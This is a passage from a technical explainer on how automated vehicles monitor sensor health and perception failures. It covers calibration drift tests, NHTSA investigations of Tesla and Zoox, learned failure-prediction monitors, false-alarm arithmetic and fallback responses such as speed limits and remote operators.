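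FlowCalib uses this effect. Its input is a short series of lidar scans, from which it removes the ground and all moving objects. It estimates how each remaining point has moved, and a neural network then judges whether the pattern of movement fits an aligned sensor. The team tested it on nuScenes, another public driving dataset, with added rotations of 0.5 to 5 degrees:

| Condition of the lidar | Samples judged correctly |
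|---|---|
| Aligned (within 0.4 degrees) | 74% |
| Turned sideways only (yaw) | 96% |
| Tilted to one side only (roll) | 93% |
| Tilted up or down only (pitch) | 25% |

The pitch result is poor, probably because tilting the sensor moves all the points up or down together, while a yaw error affects points ahead of the car and beside it differently. The system also raised a false alarm on 26% of the aligned samples, too many for a car to stop each time. Its output could still be useful evidence when averaged over thousands of scans. That output would be harder to produce on the road, though, because the team removed moving objects using the dataset's labels. A car would have to find those objects with its own perception software, which depends on the lidar being tested.

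A map provides another reference. The system compares the stored positions of fixed objects, such as signs and kerbs, with where a sensor finds them given the car's estimated position, and the difference is again a residual. A moved sign or an error in the car's estimated position can produce the same residual as a turned sensor. Measurements from many places help to separate these causes, because a turned sensor affects the residuals on every street while a moved sign affects them in only one place.

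The Safe-D team's second algorithm, DeepPOSE, checks GPS positions against the car's motion. It estimates speed and direction from the car's accelerometers and gyroscopes, reconstructs the route and compares it with the GPS route. A large, lasting difference triggers an alarm. In simulation, with a five-second observation window, it detected 16 of the 20 trips on which the GPS position wandered randomly. With a three-second window it detected just as many but raised more false alarms.

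DeepPOSE could not reliably detect the smaller GPS errors that rain caused, because its own estimate was often off by at least as much. It reached nearly 99% accuracy on its training data but only about 72% on new data. Darab and Witcher attribute the gap to overfitting, meaning the network had learned its training examples too closely.

### Catching slow drift

A loose camera may turn by a few hundredths of a degree each week. Daily measurements of its angle can vary by more than that because of traffic, temperature and how the car is loaded. An alarm threshold tight enough to catch the drift in one day's data would raise false alarms all the time, and a looser one would miss the drift for weeks.

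The solution is to add up small deviations. The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule for this in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, and Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains its design. Let $x(t)$ be the average residual on day $t$ and $m$ its normal value when the sensor is aligned. The running score is

$$S(t) = \max\bigl(0,\; S(t-1) + x(t) - m - k\bigr)$$

with an alarm when $S$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ pulls the score down each day, so ordinary variation rarely accumulates. The score also restarts at zero whenever it would become negative, which stops months of good readings from masking a new fault. A mirror-image score catches drift in the other direction.

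Suppose the daily residual has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, and the engineers choose $k = 0.05$ and $h = 0.5$. The residual exceeds its normal value by 0.14, 0.02 and 0.17 degrees on three successive days. The score starts at zero and goes to 0.09, then 0.06, then 0.18. If the sensor stays turned by 0.1 degrees, the score rises by an average of $0.1 - 0.05 = 0.05$ a day and reaches $h$ in about ten days.

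Bourazas gives an approximation for the average time to an alarm. For a lasting shift $\delta$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, let $q = (k - \delta)/\sigma$ and $b = h/\sigma + 1.166$. The average number of days is then

$$\frac{e^{2qb} - 2qb - 1}{2q^2}$$

The table compares this with a simpler alarm that goes off when one day's residual is more than 0.3 degrees (three standard deviations) above normal. The table's figures hold if readings are normally distributed and independent from day to day.

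| Lasting shift | Average days to alarm, single-day limit | Average days to alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 741 | 938 |
| 0.05 degrees | 161 | 38 |
| 0.1 degrees | 44 | 10 |
| 0.2 degrees | 6 | 4 |

The cumulative test finds a 0.1-degree shift about four times as fast and raises fewer false alarms. Its advantage shrinks as the shift grows, so engineers often run both tests. The cumulative test finds a shift of a given size most efficiently when $k$ is half that size.

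Real drift usually grows gradually. If a sensor turns by 0.01 degrees a day, the same test would raise an alarm after about 15 days, ignoring random variation. By then the sensor would be 0.15 degrees out, enough to shift the measured position of an object 100 metres away by about 0.26 metres. The last day the score was zero gives an estimate of when the problem began. A mechanic can compare that date with the car's repair record and may find, for example, that the windscreen was replaced around then.

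Testing in both directions doubles the false alarm rate, from one every 938 days to one every 469. A fleet of 1,000 cars would then have about two false alarms a day for every angle it monitored. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads to an inspection at the depot.

Readings on successive days are also seldom independent, because a cold spell or a week of heavy loads can push them all the same way. In an example from Bourazas, a test designed to give one false alarm in 200 readings gives one in 38 when each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. The usual remedy is to predict each day's value from earlier ones and apply the test to the prediction errors. Engineers also need to log any automatic recalibration, since it can remove the drift from the residuals before the test detects it.

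### Weather, shared faults and the missing reference

Rain and a dirty window can both halve a lidar's returns and shorten its range. The right response depends on the cause, because rain stops by itself but dirt needs cleaning. Dirt stays in the same part of the image as the car moves, and it usually remains after the rain stops. Data from nearby cars can also help, because a shower affects all of them. However, this evidence takes time to collect, and the causes can overlap. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* includes a separate category in its taxonomy for faults that act together. It also warns that most diagnostic models learn from datasets dominated by bad weather, with few hardware or software faults. A model trained on such data may well misclassify a failing part as a weather effect.

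Sensor fusion, which combines data from all the sensors, can hide a fault by compensating for it. The fusion software gives less weight to the degraded sensor, so the combined picture stays good, but the car loses some redundancy with no indication of which sensor is at fault. A health check therefore needs each sensor's output before fusion.

Comparing sensors cannot reveal a fault when one cause affects them all in the same way. Low sun can dazzle several forward cameras at once, and all of them may wrongly show an empty road. Adding a radar or lidar reduces this risk because it works on a different principle, though heavy snow can still cover all the sensors on the front of a car.

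An investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a camera-only driver-assistance system, shows how a monitor for such conditions can fail. Tesla added software to detect degraded camera views when it began to drop radar in 2021. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust or fog. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes.

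NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed stage in March 2026 and has not yet decided whether there is a defect. Nine crashes in about 2.4 million cars are little evidence of how often the monitor fails, and the agency believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The finding still matters for driverless cars, which need to detect the same conditions.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla how long its system takes to recognise an obscurity after it first comes into view, how long the system then takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. This information would be useful for any sensor monitor, but published studies of detection methods usually report accuracy on single frames or short clips, which does not answer these questions.

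Those studies also rely on a reference that an ordinary car lacks. Sezgin and colleagues used an indoor positioning system, and both calibration studies started from datasets that other researchers had already calibrated. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* reviews a diagnostic method that uses the radar as a fault-free reference for the camera and lidar, but on the road the radar may be the faulty sensor.

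The CUSUM test has the same weakness, because someone has to measure the normal value $m$ while the sensor is known to be aligned. If a car leaves the repair shop with a crooked camera and the software adopts that angle as normal, the score will stay near zero. Regular checks against fixed targets can guard against this, and they are still more accurate than calibration on the road. A robotaxi company can do them at its depot, but a private car may go years without one.

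## Detecting failure in scenes the system has not met before

A robotaxi can misread the road even when all its sensors are clean and aligned. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi came to a fire that emergency crews were attending. There was heavy smoke over the scene and there were no traffic cones around it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed under the guidance of a remote worker. Zoox identified no injuries and found no other event of this kind.

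The company recalled its whole fleet of 105 vehicles, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026), and released new software on 15 July. In the recall report, Zoox says the update improves an existing ability to detect smoke, but in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), it says the update adds smoke detection. Zoox left the report's cause field blank, so outsiders cannot tell whether any monitor on the car flagged the smoke. The hard braking shows only that some part of the software reacted after the car had entered the scene.

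Smoke is not unusual in cities, though it may have been unfamiliar to the software. NHTSA wrote in a July 2026 letter to developers that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and called the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency". The agency had documented several cases of driverless cars failing to respond to smoke, fire, flares or cones.

Failures in unfamiliar scenes are hard to detect from inside the car. A neural network produces an output for any input, whether or not its training data contained anything similar. The car can compare its forecast of another vehicle's path with the path that vehicle actually took, and it may detect a missed object as it approaches it, but by then it has already acted. A runtime monitor has to assess the output sooner, using indirect evidence.

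Three numbers describe how well a monitor detects failure in unfamiliar scenes. The detection rate is the share of dangerous cases in which it raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases in which it does. The warning time is the time between the alarm and the failure, such as a crash. A more sensitive threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

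### Uncertainty in the model's output

The cheapest evidence is the network's own confidence. A network that classifies objects gives each class $i$ a raw score $z_i$ and usually converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T = 1$, raw scores of 6, 3 and 0 for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "car" become probabilities of about 95%, 5% and less than 1%. The probabilities always add up to 100%, even if the object is a plume of smoke, which belongs to none of the classes. A high probability means that one class scored well above the others, which can happen even when the input is unlike anything in the training data.

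Engineers can make these values more reliable by calibrating them, which is different from the sensor calibration discussed earlier. Confidence is well calibrated if about 90% of the detections with 90% confidence are correct. A common method is to adjust $T$ until this holds on a set of test images. In the example, $T = 3$ lowers the confidence in "pedestrian" from 95% to 67%. But if the test images contain no smoke, nobody has tested whether about 90% of the detections with 90% confidence are correct in smoke.

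An ensemble provides a second measure of uncertainty. Engineers train several networks for the same task, each from a different random start, and compare their outputs. Suppose five networks put the probability of a pedestrian at 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 in one scene and at 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6 in another. The standard deviation is 0.04 in the first scene and 0.30 in the second, so the system should raise an alarm in the second. Running five networks takes roughly five times the computing power of running one. The comparison also misses any error that all five make, and networks trained on the same images tend to have similar weaknesses.

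Both methods also fail to catch some errors in object detection, because a detector assigns confidence only to the objects it reports. If it misses a pedestrian completely, it gives no low confidence value for that pedestrian, and its output looks the same as it would for an empty road.

Prediction software can also be wrong with high confidence. Zoox recalled the software on 270 vehicles in 2025 after one of its robotaxis collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), if a car edged out of a driveway and stopped while a Zoox vehicle approached at more than 40 mph (64 km/h), the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would pull out, and plan a path based on it. A monitor that flagged only low-confidence predictions would have missed this error.

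### Scores for unfamiliar input

Another approach ignores the output and measures how far the input is from the training data. The monitor takes the network's internal features, the list of numbers $\phi(x)$ that the network computes from an image $x$ on the way to its answer, and compares them with stored features from training images. One common score is the distance to the $k$-th nearest of these, $x_{(k)}$:

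$$s(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

Reconstruction error, which the lidar monitor in the previous section used, serves the same purpose if the autoencoder has learned from ordinary road scenes.

These scores measure novelty rather than failure. A detector may still find a car with an odd paint job, which makes the novelty harmless, but detectors often miss pedestrians half hidden behind parked vans, even though that sight is familiar.

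In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) ran YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on 2,693 everyday photographs of people from COCO, a public image set. The detector found 64.3% of the people. The team labelled a photograph unsafe if the detector had missed anyone in it, and tested whether three novelty scores could identify the unsafe photographs. One of the scores was the distance to the fifth-nearest training image.

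The three scores reached AUROCs of 52.5%, 53.3% and 54.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe image scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 50%. On images unlike the training data, including paintings, sketches and photographs taken in bad weather, the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC rose to 68.9%. Novelty therefore helps somewhat to predict failure when the scene is strange, but hardly at all when it is ordinary.

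Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) had reached a similar conclusion in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, from experiments on several standard datasets. A monitor that is very good at recognising unfamiliar images can still give a false impression of safety, and ranking monitors by that skill does not identify the one that catches the most errors. They argue that researchers should judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it rejects.

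### Comparing independent perception systems

A function monitor checks for errors directly by comparing the outputs of two or more perception systems covering the same road. These comparisons test whether the software has interpreted the sensor data correctly, which it may fail to do even when the sensors are working properly. The comparisons in the previous section instead reveal a misaligned sensor.

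Aslam, Habib and colleagues built one into a Volkswagen ID.3 at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany (*Connected Dependability Cage*, 2026). One neural network found objects in the camera images and another found them in the lidar data. Each network listed its objects' class, position and size.

The monitor compares only the objects inside a "safe zone" around the car. Comparing every object on the two lists would cause constant alarms, because a lidar has a longer range and a wider view than a camera. The monitor calculates the zone from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and dimensions, so the zone grows with speed and bends with the steering. It then checks whether the objects in the zone match in class, distance and size across the two lists, and raises a safety flag if the differences exceed the limits set in a hazard analysis.

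In the full design, the software compares several different perception models and leaves out any that disagrees with the majority. The test car had only two models, so a disagreement left no majority and led to an emergency stop.

The team tested the monitor in a car park by putting a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the picture as a truck. The lidar detected a sparse group of points, which its network did not classify. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor raised its flag and the car stopped, which was reasonable because the box was a real obstacle. The test also shows a drawback of the safe zone. The comparison only starts when an object is already close, so the warning time is short by design.

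An earlier paper from the group, *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024), sets out the comparison step by step. The algorithm's main weakness is that the monitor returns "valid" if both lists are empty, which is correct on an empty road but wrong when both systems miss the same pedestrian. Smoke thick enough to hide a fire engine from a camera could also hide it from a lidar.

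The 2024 experiments used a 1:8 scale model car. Its two perception systems were even less independent than the use of two sensors suggests, because both used the same type of detector and got their distances from the same lidar camera. The monitor produced the expected result in all three tests. It ignored a wooden dummy outside the zone, flagged the dummy inside the zone when only one system detected it, and accepted a traffic light that both systems detected.

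The 2026 car also had an anomaly monitor, which used autoencoders and related networks to look for unfamiliar objects in the camera image. In a test, a person lay down in the middle of the car park. The training data contained pedestrians but none lying down, so the monitor flagged the person, stopped the car and saved the recording. The team then retrained the perception network on that recording and repeated the test. This time the network recognised the pedestrian, and the monitor did not raise a flag or trigger an emergency stop.

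This is a useful demonstration of how a car can collect its own training examples, but it is weak evidence of anything more. The second test repeated the scene the network had just learned, so it does not show how the network would handle a different person lying elsewhere at night. Retraining also removed a layer of protection, because the car now depended on its ordinary planning software to stop. Aslam and colleagues describe all their tests as qualitative and give no detection or false-alarm rates.

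### Rules about motion and distance

Some monitors use rules about how objects move and how much space a car needs, instead of a learned model. A plausibility rule might reject a car that appears to jump 5 metres between two frames 0.05 seconds apart, since that would take a speed of 360 km/h. Another might treat it as an error if a person beside a stationary vehicle vanishes. That rule is relevant to a third Zoox recall, covered in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). When stopped or barely moving, a Zoox vehicle could lose track of a person lying right next to it and drive off.

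The simplest distance rule uses the time to collision, which is the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second has 3 seconds. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from 2017, is more cautious because it assumes that the car in front may brake at any moment. For a following car at speed $v_r$ and a leading car at speed $v_f$, it requires a gap of at least

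$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

The first three terms are the distance the following car needs if it accelerates at $a$ during its reaction time $\rho$ and then brakes at $b_r$. The last term is the distance the leading car covers while braking at $b_f$. With both cars at 20 metres a second, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, $a = 2$, $b_r = 6$ and $b_f = 8$ metres per second squared, the minimum gap is 22 metres.

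An engineer can inspect such rules line by line, and they work the same way in a new scene. But the positions and speeds in the formula come from perception. If perception misses a pedestrian, the monitor has no gap or closing speed to check, so it cannot detect a violation. Sensor measurements can also arrive in the wrong order, a problem Mehmed (2019) had to deal with in *Runtime Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* when developing a similar monitor called Safe Driving Envelope Verification.

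### Learning to predict failures

The last family of monitors learns from past failures. Zimmermann and colleagues trained theirs on photographs labelled by whether YOLOv8 had missed someone. The monitor combines the detector's internal features with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from images without labels. Two small networks convert these into lists of 64 numbers, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the monitor calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

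$$s = \frac{e_1 \cdot e_2}{\lVert e_1 \rVert\,\lVert e_2 \rVert}$$

Training makes the angle small when the detector has found everyone in the image and large when it has missed someone. On the COCO photographs, the monitor's AUROC was 92.9%, compared with 54.3% for the best novelty score. With the threshold set to reject 5% of the safe images, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, up from 64.3% without a monitor.

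Some of this gain may come from rejecting crowded photographs, where the detector is most likely to miss somebody. The paper does not report the share of all images rejected, and on the road each rejection would be an alarm. The gain was also smaller on unfamiliar images. The share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4% in photographs of bad weather, and from 29.1% to 34.2% across all six unfamiliar image types. Zimmermann and colleagues write in their conclusion that the figure is about 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar types of image, but their own results contradict this.

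Failing to detect a person does not always cause a crash, and a crash can happen when no single module has obviously failed. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) therefore monitors the whole chain from object detection to vehicle control. It reads the messages passed between the modules of Apollo, an open-source ADS from the Chinese company Baidu. These messages contain the detected objects, their predicted paths, the planned path and the control commands. A small neural network combines the last five frames, recorded 20 times a second, and estimates the risk of a collision within the next three seconds. Each estimate takes 2.49 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

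The team drove Apollo in the CARLA simulator in two situations. In the first, six other vehicles cut in or braked suddenly on a motorway. In the second, Apollo crossed a junction without a protected green light while five vehicles turned or crossed. Each run used different speeds, positions and timings. They trained the monitor on about six hours of driving in each situation and tested it on other runs, including 25 motorway runs and 99 junction runs that ended in a collision.

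The alarm threshold was set on separate data, with a target of false alarms on 5% of safe frames. On the motorway, the learned monitor detected 48.9% of the frames that came within three seconds of a collision. An autoencoder with the same inputs detected 11.1%, while time to collision and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) detected none. At the junction, the learned monitor detected 64.8%, time to collision 35.0%, the autoencoder 23.4% and RSS 2.0%. It is understandable that the two rules, time to collision and RSS, did poorly on the motorway, because each was designed for a particular type of conflict and these runs mixed several.

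Detecting half the dangerous frames can be enough, because one alarm before the crash may be all the car needs. Counted by run, the monitor detected all 25 motorway collisions and 98 of the 99 at the junction. But the published percentages also imply how many collision-free runs set off an alarm:

| Situation and target false-alarm rate | Collisions detected, 1 frame | Safe runs with an alarm, 1 frame | Collisions detected, 3 frames in a row | Safe runs with an alarm, 3 frames in a row |
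|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 5% | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 | 25 of 25 | 39 of 50 |
| Motorway, 1% | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 | 16 of 25 | 19 of 50 |
| Junction, 5% | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 | 91 of 99 | 18 of 33 |
| Junction, 1% | 64 of 99 | 4 of 33 | 55 of 99 | 2 of 33 |

At the more sensitive setting, the monitor raised at least one alarm in 84% of the safe motorway runs, each about 20 seconds long. A monitor that raised alarms at random this often could also "detect" most collisions. At the junction, time to collision similarly caught all 99 collisions because it triggered an alarm in all 132 runs.

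The warning times need the same caution. The median was 4.2 seconds on the motorway and 2.8 seconds at the junction, compared with 1.1 seconds for time to collision. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared loses only about 32 km/h in 1.1 seconds, which is not enough to stop from normal city speed, so a longer warning would be valuable. However, Cheng and colleagues count a frame as dangerous only if a collision follows within three seconds, so at least half of the motorway warnings began on frames that count as safe. Some of these may be real early warnings, and others may be false alarms that happened to come before a crash.

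EvoEye's main novelty is how it collects more training data. After each simulated run $x$ with $n$ time steps, the software calculates the monitor's average error,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert \hat{y}_i - y_i \rvert$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted risk and $y_i$ is 1 if a collision followed within three seconds and 0 if not. It then picks an earlier run and looks at others with similar settings. If the monitor's errors there are large or vary a lot, the software is likely to create another run nearby. Otherwise it usually tries settings from anywhere in the permitted range. It retrains the monitor after every 20 new runs.

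After six hours of looking for the monitor's mistakes in the simulator, detection at the 5% setting rose from 48.9% to 56.4% of dangerous frames on the motorway and from 64.8% to 75.0% at the junction. The new version detected 31.2% of the dangerous frames that the first had missed on the motorway and 47.9% of those it had missed at the junction. With six hours of randomly chosen runs, these figures were only 13.5% and 38.8%, and a search for as many collisions as possible did slightly worse. Looking for the monitor's mistakes is evidently a better use of simulator time than looking for crashes, some of which the monitor can already predict.

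But the search can only vary what the programmers made variable, which was mostly the speeds, positions and timing of other cars, so it could run for a year without producing a scene with smoke.

### Why most alarms are false

Hazardous scenes are far rarer on the road than in these tests. In Cheng and colleagues' motorway data, 3.8% of frames came just before a collision. Suppose instead that 1 scene in 10,000 is hazardous, and that a monitor detects 99% of hazardous scenes but also raises an alarm in 1% of safe ones. In a million scenes, it would detect 99 of the 100 hazardous ones and raise 9,999 false alarms. Only about 1 alarm in 100 would be correct.

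In general, for a hazard frequency $p$, detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)}$$

When hazards are rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% hardly changes that share. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the hazard frequency, so if 1 in 10,000 scenes is hazardous, only about 1 in 10,000 safe scenes can trigger an alarm.

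If each scene lasts one second, the example monitor raises 36 false alarms an hour. A car could not make an emergency stop each time, though it might be able to slow down slightly. The EvoEye monitor would do much worse, because its published results imply that it flagged about 7% of safe motorway frames, above the team's 5% target. If its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same but only 1 frame in 10,000 were dangerous, about 1 in 1,400 flagged frames would be dangerous.

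Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting until an alarm has lasted for several frames. This helped little on the motorway, where 42 of the 50 safe runs contained at least one flagged frame and 39 contained three in a row. If false alarms were independent and affected 7% of frames, only about 7 runs would contain three in a row. But successive frames are 0.05 seconds apart and show almost the same scene, so whatever caused a false alarm in one frame usually caused one in the next two. Waiting worked better at the junction, where it cut the number of safe runs with false alarms from 26 to 18, but the monitor then missed seven more collisions.

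The other way is to require two different monitors to agree. Much depends on whether their errors are independent:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Hazards detected | Safe scenes with an alarm | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Both of two monitors, independent errors | 98% | 0.01% | 50% |
| Both of two monitors, second repeats a fifth of the first's false alarms | 98% | 0.2% | 5% |

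Adding the second monitor makes alarms 50 times as reliable if the two monitors err independently, but only about five times as reliable if they share a fifth of their false alarms. A third monitor that erred in the same scenes would add nothing.

Shared errors are also a problem when the aim is to miss fewer hazards. If two perception systems each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, both miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000. If half of their misses have a common cause, such as smoke or a pedestrian hidden behind a van, both miss about 1 in 200. A company can estimate this overlap from recorded failures. Without that estimate, it can tell little about the combined system from each system's detection rate.

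### Does a learned monitor fail along with the system it watches?

A basic objection to learned monitors is that they can share the errors of the networks they check. If a perception network fails in smoke because its training data contained none, a monitor trained on similar data will have had no examples of smoke either. The absence of a warning would then be least reliable in the unfamiliar scenes that engineers installed the monitor to detect.

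One reply is that the monitor has an easier job, because it only has to detect that something is wrong, not identify the smoke or locate the fire engine behind it. Designers can also make "unsafe" the default, as Zimmermann and colleagues do in their monitor. Two random lists of 64 numbers almost never point in similar directions, so if an unfamiliar image produced meaningless output from both networks, the angle between the outputs would be large and the monitor would reject the image.

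The paper's own results show that strange images do not reliably produce large angles. If they did, the monitor would have rejected nearly all the paintings, tattoos and sketches on which the detector did badly. Instead, the AUROC fell from 92.9% to 80.3%, and the detector had still missed about two-thirds of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. A trained network's output for a strange image is not random and often looks normal.

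A better approach is to give the monitor information that the driving system lacks. DINO was trained on different images and in a different way, so its gaps should overlap less with the detector's. But a monitor trained on the same labels with only DINO's features raised the share of people found to just 69.1%, compared with 84.5% for the combination. The car also has to run another large network on every frame, and Zimmermann and colleagues have not measured the delay.

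Designers can also use a second channel that does not use machine learning. The Connected Dependability Cage includes a backup that groups lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, with rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. This backup avoids the problem of gaps in training data, but its shapes may not fit every case, such as a person lying on the road. Aslam and colleagues have not yet tested the switch from the neural networks to this backup.

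Retraining a monitor on its mistakes, as EvoEye does, answers the objection only for failures that someone has recorded or can already simulate. After the June fire, Zoox could add smoke to that list. The first car to meet a condition that isn't on the list will still depend on how independent its monitors are.

A monitor can still be useful if it shares weaknesses with the driving system. Guérin and colleagues recommend judging it by the share of the driving system's actual failures that it detects. A monitor that detects 60 out of 100 failures with few false alarms makes the car safer, even if the other 40 have a cause that affects both systems. But shared weaknesses make it wrong to multiply the driving system's failure rate by the monitor's general miss rate, which is a common shortcut. If a driving system fails once in 10,000 scenes and its monitor misses 1% of hazards in general, the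 rate of undetected failures is one in a million scenes only if the monitor also misses 1% of the scenes in which that particular system fails.

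## What the vehicle does when it detects a decline

An alarm makes a car safer only if the driving software responds to it. The software can carry on, slow down, give up a function such as changing lanes, ask a person for help or stop. The right response depends on what the car can still do and how much distance it has left to react. Every response except carrying on adds dangers of its own, so a car shouldn't stop at every alarm.

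### From health signals to a response

Schubert and colleagues (2026) list several health signals for a perception function in a Level 4 prototype: uncertainty estimates from the neural network, a temperature reading and a yes-or-no flag for complete impairment. A computer that has failed completely can't report anything, so they suggest a "heartbeat", a regular signal whose absence triggers an alarm in separate hardware.

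Planning software can't use most of these signals directly. It can't work out a safe speed from a camera temperature of 90°C, for example. The monitoring software has to convert the signals into estimates of capability, such as how hard the car can brake and how far ahead it can reliably detect a stopped vehicle. The planner can then use an estimated detection range of 80 metres to limit the car's speed.

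When several signals concern the same capability, the cautious rule is to use the worst one. But the more signals there are, the more often a false low reading slows the car unnecessarily. If each of 20 independent signals is wrongly low 1% of the time, at least one is wrongly low 18% of the time, and the car drives more slowly than it needs to during those periods. Averaging the signals avoids this, but then 19 healthy signals can mask one real fault. The Bayesian network described earlier is a compromise that weighs each signal by how closely it is linked to the condition of the part.

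Methods for deciding what the car should do, given its estimated capability, are less developed. Schubert and colleagues held workshops on this problem in autotech.agil, a German research project with around 40 institutions. They found no simple way to derive the car's responses systematically, so engineers have to work them out case by case. They also did not settle the thresholds at which a value counts as misbehaviour.

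### How sensor range limits speed

One response follows from simple mechanics. Suppose a car is travelling at speed $v$, takes a time $\tau$ to detect an obstacle and apply the brakes, and then slows down at a rate $b$. The distance it needs to stop is

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), with a delay of one second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car covers 30 metres before the brakes act and 112.5 metres while braking, about 143 metres in all. Now suppose that fog or a dirty window has cut the range at which it can detect a stopped vehicle to $D$. The highest speed from which it can still stop in time is

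$$v_{\max} = -b\tau + \sqrt{b^2\tau^2 + 2bD}$$

For a range of 80 metres, this gives about 21.6 metres a second, or 78 km/h. The table shows other ranges and the effect of one more second of delay.

| Detection range | Highest safe speed, 1-second delay | Highest safe speed, 2-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 143 metres | 108 km/h | 96 km/h |
| 80 metres | 78 km/h | 67 km/h |
| 40 metres | 52 km/h | 42 km/h |
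| 20 metres | 33 km/h | 25 km/h |

The car must already be below this speed when the obstacle comes into range. If it is still travelling at 30 metres per second when a stopped vehicle appears 80 metres ahead, it hits it at about 80 km/h. Even emergency braking at 8 metres per second squared would only reduce the impact speed to 36 km/h.

Detecting the loss of range takes time too. Suppose a car enters a fog bank at 30 metres a second, its monitor takes two seconds to detect the fog, and the car then slows gently at 2 metres per second squared. The car reaches 21.6 metres a second about six seconds after entering the fog. In that time it travels nearly 170 metres, too fast to stop for an obstacle 80 metres ahead.

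These figures assume a stationary obstacle and a road with reasonable grip. The safe speed is higher if the traffic ahead keeps moving and much lower on ice. A sudden, complete loss of forward sensing is harder to handle because the car has to steer through the whole braking distance using the last good data it recorded.

### Giving up functions in steps

A system degrades gracefully if it responds to a loss of capability by dropping the functions it can no longer perform safely and keeping the rest. Zoox designed its robotaxi to do this. The car has two high-voltage batteries, two drive motors and steering at both ends, and either battery can power either motor. If one battery fails, the other powers the whole car, which can finish its trip or return to base. In its safety report, Zoox (2021) calls this "fail-operational", meaning that it keeps working after a fault. A "fail-safe" system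 does no damage when it fails, but it may stop working.

Zoox's car has a system called a robot monitor that tracks the car's overall health and selects a response to problems. If dirt, damage or an internal fault degrades a sensor, the monitor can try to clean the sensor, or it can slow or stop the car. The car has no fixed front or back and normally drives either way, so the monitor can also limit it to the direction in which the degraded sensor matters less.

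Two computers with separate power supplies can each control the car's steering and speed, and they constantly check each other for failures. A disagreement between them does not show which one is wrong, so each computer has to be good at detecting its own faults. Zoox describes the chance of an undetected failure as extremely low but gives no figure, and it gives no thresholds or response times for the monitor, so outsiders cannot judge how well it works. Monitoring the car's parts is also little help when the sensors work but the scene is unfamiliar, as when a Zoox car drove into smoke in June 2026.

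A car can also degrade its operation by handing some decisions to a person. In *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025) propose a method that uses a remote operator, and evaluate it in a laboratory and on a test track with parcel delivery as the example. They belong to the Clausthal group whose monitor compares objects within a safe zone around the car. If the monitor finds that the car has left its operational design domain (ODD) or broken a safety requirement, a fallback takes over, and an operator with live sensor data can intervene.

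The operator doesn't have to take over all the driving. In one of the paper's examples, a car on a German motorway detects a vehicle with its hazard lights on, partly blocking the lane. The operator slows the car while it passes the vehicle, then returns full control to it. Aniculaesei and colleagues call the method formally verifiable, meaning engineers can check mathematically whether it meets its requirements. Such a check can establish who is in charge at each moment, but not that the alarms are correct.

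Time is the main constraint on this approach. A car at 30 metres a second travels 150 metres in the five seconds an operator might need to understand the scene, which is more than its stopping distance in the earlier example. The car therefore has to slow down by itself before the operator can help it through or around the problem. The method also needs a network fast enough to send large amounts of sensor data. Aniculaesei and colleagues point to a network along 280 km of roads in Lower Saxony, but they leave connecting a control centre to it for future work. A car that loses its connection must still reach a minimal risk condition alone, as Level 4 requires.

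### Predicting capability further along the route

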